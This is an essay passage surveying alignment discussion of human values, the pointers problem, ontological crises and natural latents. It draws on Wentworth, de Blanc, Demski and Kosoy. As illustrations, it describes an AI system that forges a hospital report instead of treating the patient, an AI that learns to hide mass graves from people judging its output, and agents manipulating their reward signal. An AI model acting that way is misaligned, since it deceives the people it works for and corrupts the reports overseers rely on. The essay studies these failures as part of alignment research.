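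In the drinking case, the model treats the evening's pleasure as evidence about the drinker's values instead of giving a rule about decisions. The pleasure is weak evidence if alcohol explains most of it, and stronger evidence if the drinker also enjoys dancing when sober, once the embarrassment has passed. This doesn't determine whether to obey a drunk person's instructions tonight. With akrasia, the model treats words and actions as fallible evidence, so nobody has to choose between them. But it assumes that one valuation fits the whole person, and a person's rewards might be easier to describe as the product of two valuations that alternate.

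### Objections from hunger, drugs and upbringing

Rats find a strong dose of salt unpleasant when they have enough salt, but rewarding when they are starved of it. A commenter argued that Wentworth and Lorell would have to describe this as a change of values, and that it is more informative to say the rats always value homeostasis, a stable balance within the body. Wentworth replied that if a single valuation that includes homeostasis gives the shorter description, their model also implies that the rats' values never changed. The reply is convincing, and it covers bad moods caused by hunger too. It also makes the answer depend on how much an observer knows about the body, since someone who had never heard of salt balance would see two valuations.

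Another commenter imagined someone whose brain stops producing reward signals, but who has a device for programming new ones. The person would probably try to restore their old responses, so it seems their values must exist somewhere other than in the reward. Wentworth compared this to a messaging app whose owner loses the main database and restores it from a temporary copy. The database is still the authoritative record in normal operation. That seems a fair description of ordinary brains, but Wentworth thereby concedes that in the commenter's example the stored beliefs decide what the reward will be.

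Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain's reward system shapes motivation, disputed the drug example. Some people say that a drug is awesome and plan to take it again, without regarding it as an intrusion on their real desires. Byrnes suggested that the difference depends on how people feel about the thought of themselves pursuing the drug. Someone who dislikes that thought, perhaps for social reasons, will describe the craving as coming from outside themselves. So the judgement that a drug has corrupted the reward signal, which Wentworth and Lorell present as a discovery, may come from the person's self-image.

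Wentworth found this mostly compatible with the model. People's beliefs about the world include beliefs about themselves, so if a drug and the thought of pursuing it produce different rewards, people will assign them different values. This accommodates Byrnes's observation but doesn't settle which value should count when the two conflict, which was the original difficulty with akrasia.

It is harder to say whether people endorse the values they absorb from those around them. A commenter described a child who grows up feeling good about dutiful work because their friends have a puritan work ethic. With different parents, the same child might have learned to love puzzles instead. An adult can also move to a new community and find, a few years later, that they have adopted its politics. The tests can classify this as a real change in values, but people looking back may still be unsure whether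 they endorse it.

### Values and what other people call good

Wentworth returned to social pressure in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), which argues that a person's values are roughly the things they feel "yumminess" or yearning for when they imagine them. He uses "goodness" to mean roughly the messages people spread about what others should value. People learn these messages from parents, teachers, religion and films. Some help everyone to cooperate, while others mainly make children easier to manage. People who try to feel what they are told to feel often fail. For example, a gay man in a hostile society usually stays attracted to men and also becomes ashamed or lonely.

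He did not recommend ignoring the rules, since people who ignore them may end up distrusted, broke or in prison. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), he argued that people can keep the good parts of Goodness without most of the rest.

Byrnes objected that people internalise many social norms completely. A twelve-year-old who copies her clothes from older teenagers is deeply enthusiastic about them, and would be insulted to hear that she only likes them because others do. Wentworth agreed that the style is part of her values if it triggers the feeling of yearning on its own. If she yearns to be liked instead, then being liked is the value. By the same reasoning, the puritan child's love of work is real regardless of how the child acquired it.

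The strongest reply compared the gay man with a heroin addict. Both yearn for something that the people around them condemn, so Wentworth's definitions don't seem to distinguish them. The commenter thought any adequate account must do so, and suggested that the addict who wants to stop wanting heroin is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man who wishes he were straight is mistaken.

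Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth said that heroin can overwrite a person's values, which complicates the comparison because in 2024 he and Lorell had described a drug rush as interference with the signal. The two statements are compatible if a single rush is interference and a long addiction changes the person's values, but then the model needs a criterion for when interference becomes a change in values.

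The 2024 model still handles the addict and the gay man better than the appeal to yumminess does, because it allows feelings to be explained away. The chemistry of heroin accounts for much of the addict's craving, and fear of other people's reactions accounts for much of the gay man's shame. But the result depends on what the person believes about causes, as it does for the two diners. A man who has been taught that his attraction is a temptation from the devil could explain it away the same way. Under the model, his only mistake would be his belief about the devil.

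## What values refer to: the pointers problem

Even if everyone agreed on which of a person's wants count as their values, those wants would still be about things like friends, dogs and dinner, which don't appear in the equations of physics. The example "Preferences Over Quantum Fields" in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* raises the problems of how to tie the high-level things people value to anything physically measurable, and how an AI system can keep track of those values when its model of physics changes. The world consists of quantum fields, so values must ultimately concern arrangements of them. But people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields, and physicists still cared about their friends after discovering that the world isn't classical.

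### Carrying a goal into a new model

An ontological crisis occurs when a different world-model replaces the one in which a goal was stated. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world using only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its designers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, the agent no longer has a way to evaluate its goal.

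De Blanc's remedy is to translate each new state back into the old model. Let *U* give a utility to every state of the old model, and let *φ* take each state *s* of the new model to the old state it best matches. The utility of *s* is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=(U\circ\varphi)(s)=U(\varphi(s))$$

If *s* matches several old states, *φ* assigns each a probability, and the agent uses these to average the states' utilities. To find *φ*, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect directly. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

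De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it then discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program matched the ends to the ends and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old interior cells, so the right-hand end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope. But if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give utility 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is hard to say whether that is what the agent "really" wanted.

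De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also returns its best match even when that match is poor. An agent could avoid the problem by defining its goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximising a reward it receives as input. De Blanc found this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

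### A patient in a distant hospital

De Blanc wrote about one agent changing its mind. *The Pointers Problem* concerns two agents with different world-models, a person and an AI system that is trying to help. Wentworth models the person's world as a network of variables *X*, linked by cause and effect. The person chooses the action *A* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(X)\mid do(A)\,]$$

where *do*(*A*) means that the person sets *A* by choice, so the expectation reflects only what the action causes. Most of the variables in *X* are latent variables, which the person infers from observations and never observes directly. Eyes register light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. Human values are mostly about these inferred things.

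Human values are also about the true state of the things people care about. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and that hope is about the missing person, even if no news ever comes. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. A solution must also define "correspond" in a form that an AI system could use as an objective.

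For example, suppose someone wants a patient in a distant hospital to recover. They give recovery a utility of 1 and anything else 0, but they will only ever see the hospital's report, which they trust. An AI system can treat the patient and report honestly, or it can forge the report.

| Action | Chance that the report reads "well" | Chance that the patient recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 0.8 | 0.8 |
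| Forge the report | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the AI scores actions by how the person will judge the outcome, forging gets 1.0 and treating gets 0.8. Scoring them by the patient's real state reverses the order. In Wentworth's own example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in it, so the AI learns that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

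The person could rank the AI's actions instead of the reports. That would work here, because anyone who reads "forge the report" can see what's wrong. Wentworth expects it to fail in general, because people can't predict all the effects of an AI's actions and their models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

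Watching what the person does is no better, as an exchange in the comments showed with a short piece of algebra. Let *o* be everything the person will observe, and average out the latent variables to get a new utility function:

$$\hat{u}(o,a)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(X)\mid o,\,do(A=a)\,]$$

An agent that maximises *û* makes the same choices as one that maximises *u*. In the hospital example, a person who understands both options and cares about the patient would behave like someone who cares only about paperwork and values a "well" report at 1 after treatment and 0.2 after forgery. The AI can't tell from their choices which person it is working for.

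So far, the person and the AI have at least meant the same thing by recovery. Suppose instead that the person believes in premodern medicine and wants the patient's humours to be balanced, the blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile that doctors once thought governed health. The AI's model contains bacteria and white blood cells, but nothing that matches a balance of humours. The person can still form expectations, and may feel sure that bleeding the patient would help. But the right-hand column of the table is empty, because no real balance exists for the person's estimate to be wrong about. The AI can adopt the person's model and bleed the patient, or keep its own model, in which *u* is undefined.

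Wentworth illustrates this point with a person who values the happiness of ghosts. He adds that even the obvious explanation of the mass-graves case, that the AI pursued people's estimates rather than the truth, assumes that a true score exists.

### How much embeddedness explains

Wentworth's 2020 post gives the person a full Cartesian boundary, explicitly to set embeddedness aside, but the pointers problem still arises. For example, Alexei, the video-game player who stands outside the game world, could grow fond of a character he sees only occasionally and be mistaken about what sort of thing it is. This counts against the 2019 claim that all nine examples are symptoms of embeddedness.

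Wentworth makes a better case for a connection in a later review of his own post. An embedded agent's world-model has to represent something larger than itself. Programmers do this with infinite lists by storing a rule that generates the items and computing only the ones they need. Wentworth thinks people's world-models are "lazy" in the same way. Someone can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without estimating it, because choosing requires only a comparison between options. If utility is a sum of many terms and an action affects only one, the agent can ignore the rest. A person's values can therefore depend on variables they have never thought about.

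Nobody can list the variables a person cares about, because a person is smaller than the world. That limit doesn't explain the trouble with humours, since even an agent with unlimited memory could state its goal in terms of a false theory. It would then need something like *φ* when it found a better theory. AIXI avoids this problem only because its goal is about its own input.

The review's account of how Wentworth reached the idea also suggests a source other than embeddedness. He had been reading about the economics of how firms set incentives, and noticed that sometimes nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight. A limited view of the world is enough to cause this. For example, someone might pay to have their name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system, and never learn that a technician removed it before launch.

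One commenter thought that embeddedness made part of the problem easier. A Cartesian agent can refer to its values as whatever its specification lists. A person is a physical system that can be described in many ways, and each description may assign somewhat different wants. The commenter compared asking for someone's true values to asking for the true fraction for pi, when 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate. He or she concluded that designers can only ask an AI to model the person well and satisfy the values in that model, and found this somewhat reassuring because it seemed more achievable. Wentworth replied that if he hard-coded a utility function into a robot, people could describe its circuits as having other goals, but "the utility function I hard-coded" would still refer to one thing. His example shows that a system open to many descriptions can still have one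 definite utility function, but not that people have one, since nobody wrote theirs down.

### Whose beliefs the AI should use

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, endorsed Wentworth's statement of the problem but did not want researchers to impose a translation from outside. He argued that the right way to handle a mismatch depends on the preferences of the person being helped, so the AI should use that person's prior (their beliefs before seeing evidence) as well as their utility function. If an AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI may make plans the person doesn't trust, even with a perfect utility function. If the person does trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from the person's prior will trust it too, so using that prior loses nothing.

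One objection is that human beliefs are often terrible. Demski answers that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their brains or behaviour. People already have experience with valuing things that turn out not to exist, and the AI should learn how they think such cases should be handled.

He later illustrated this with depression, which people treat as a single hidden condition but many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that understood how all the symptoms interact might have no variable for depression. It shouldn't just persuade people that they are cured, and it would do a poor job with their cruder model. Demski suggested that it use whatever model people believe tracks depression best, much as a patient may trust a brilliant psychiatrist to judge their depression better than they can. By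 the same reasoning, a believer in humours who learned about bacteria might conclude that they had wanted a healthy patient all along. The AI could then treat the infection without having to find the humours.

Some commenters thought ghosts posed no difficulty, because if ghosts don't exist, nobody has to make them happy, and most of a person's other values are unaffected. Demski replied with the example of a person who justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the happiness of their ancestors' ghosts. Such a person might not trust their own first reaction to learning that ghosts don't exist, and would need help working out what a good reaction is. Using their prior would then only postpone the question, because the AI would have to know which kinds of reflection they would endorse.

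Wentworth agreed that the best solution would need this kind of philosophical work. But he expected there to be a general method of finding correspondences that would return an error for ghosts rather than a wrong answer.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had described something very similar. Kosoy thought the post's main omission was that the user is a learner, with many hypotheses about the world and a utility function that has to apply to all of them. Kosoy proposed starting with a loose basic model that contains the things the user cares about, and giving each hypothesis a map from its own states to that model. The utility of a state is then the utility of whatever it maps to, as in de Blanc's *U*∘*φ*, except that the maps are there from the beginning. This removes the crisis if the basic model is loose enough.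 But if the basic model contains humours, a hypothesis about bacteria has to specify which states of the body count as balanced, or the user can't consider it.

It is also unclear how an AI given the user's prior could do better than the user, if the user already acts almost optimally by that prior. Kosoy answers that the AI has different inputs and outputs, including access to a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

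### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth has since worked mainly on when correspondences exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable *Λ* is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows *Λ*, *X*₁ carries no further information about *X*₂.
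- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out *Λ*, and so is *X*₂ alone.

If both hold, Alice can be sure that *Λ* is a function of any latent variable Bob uses, as long as his also mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each observation determines *Λ*, so *Λ* is information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, and Bob's variable must contain all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that this guarantee fails without redundancy. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's variable is a function of both only if each observation determines it. Small errors in the conditions cause only small errors in the translation.

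Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times on Monday and 1,000 times on Tuesday. The bias mediates between the two days, because someone who knows it learns nothing about Tuesday's flips from Monday's. Redundancy also roughly holds, because either day's flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. If Alice's variable is the bias and Bob's is how the weight is distributed in the metal, Alice can expect Bob's variable to determine hers, at least approximately.

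Other facts about the coin meet only one of the conditions. The full record of Monday's flips mediates, but nobody could work it out from Tuesday's. The side that came up more often on Monday is nearly redundant. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who sees only Tuesday's flips has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, compared with one bit for a fair flip. But it doesn't mediate, because a coin that mostly lands heads might do so 60 or 90 percent of the time, and Monday's flips help to show which.

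A patient's recovery may be close to a natural latent, since temperature, appetite and blood tests each tend to show whether the patient has recovered. A balance of humours is a harder case, because the believer and the AI disagree about how patients will look after a bleeding, and the theorem applies only to observations that both agents predict in the same way. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a translation for the beliefs that most need one. Even where it applies, it shows only that a translation exists, and the agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

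There may also be far too many natural latents. Robert Adragna, a research fellow working on the theory of agency, points out that a collection of dogs has a natural latent for what all the dogs share, and possibly another for every smaller group. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more. An AI system presumably won't learn a concept for each group, and the theorem doesn't predict which concepts it will learn.

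Wentworth and Lorell have evidence that minds converge on similar concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the candidate meanings before they hear the word. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. This is decent evidence of convergence on concepts like "dog", but values involve other concepts on which minds may not converge.

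### From dogs to love

In *The Plan – 2025 Update*, Wentworth hopes this work will teach researchers enough about concepts to search an AI's own concepts for a good target and then redirect its planning towards that target. The target need not be the whole of human values. A commenter on *The Plan 2022 Update* noted that he had already moved from targeting human values as a whole towards something like corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

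In the 2025 post, Wentworth calls natural latents "a major foothold" but lists many questions they leave open. They help to identify which variables belong in a high-level description, such as the energy, volume and number of particles of a gas, but are little help in finding the laws that connect those variables. He calls the question of how a neural network represents the structure of its environment "wide open". In 2022, he reported that he and another person had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells on a grid, and that it "basically did not work". A more local version worked quite well in a network that generates images.

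Critics of the 2025 post doubted that the method would ever reach values. One argued that love, humour and probably consciousness depend on how human minds are built, so they may be natural concepts for people but not for AI systems. This seems less worrying for language models, because they learn largely from what people have written, and predicting that writing takes some grasp of love and jokes. But Ngo's distinction between finding a concept and caring about it still applies. The critic also argued that how people's values change as they reflect depends on how human minds are built, and a model could understand love fully without changing its mind as a person would.

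Another critic objected to the idea of redirecting a mind at all, because values seem to be spread messily through it. The critic found it hard to imagine a small edit that would make someone alone on an island work on one mathematical problem for fifty years, since the person would keep asking why they were doing it. A third commenter replied that people can plan for goals they don't have almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning is separable from wanting, at least for short periods. The critic agreed that this holds for about ten minutes of work, and after more thought became somewhat more optimistic about longer periods.

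It is hard to judge whether values have natural latents, because hardly anyone has tried to construct natural latents for them. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It also argues that the connection between the mathematics and the examples is explained too loosely. It proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the theory, which starts with balls, oranges and a dog called Fido and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

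In the comments, one reader proposed adding honesty, and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. Another asked the same about soldiers who lay an ambush. Both cases involve deception, but people hesitate to call either dishonest. Another commenter attributed this to the word "honesty" implying approval, so an ambush that seems justified doesn't feel like a clear case of dishonesty. If that is right, an AI system can't fully translate the word without already knowing what people approve of, which the translation was supposed to help it learn.
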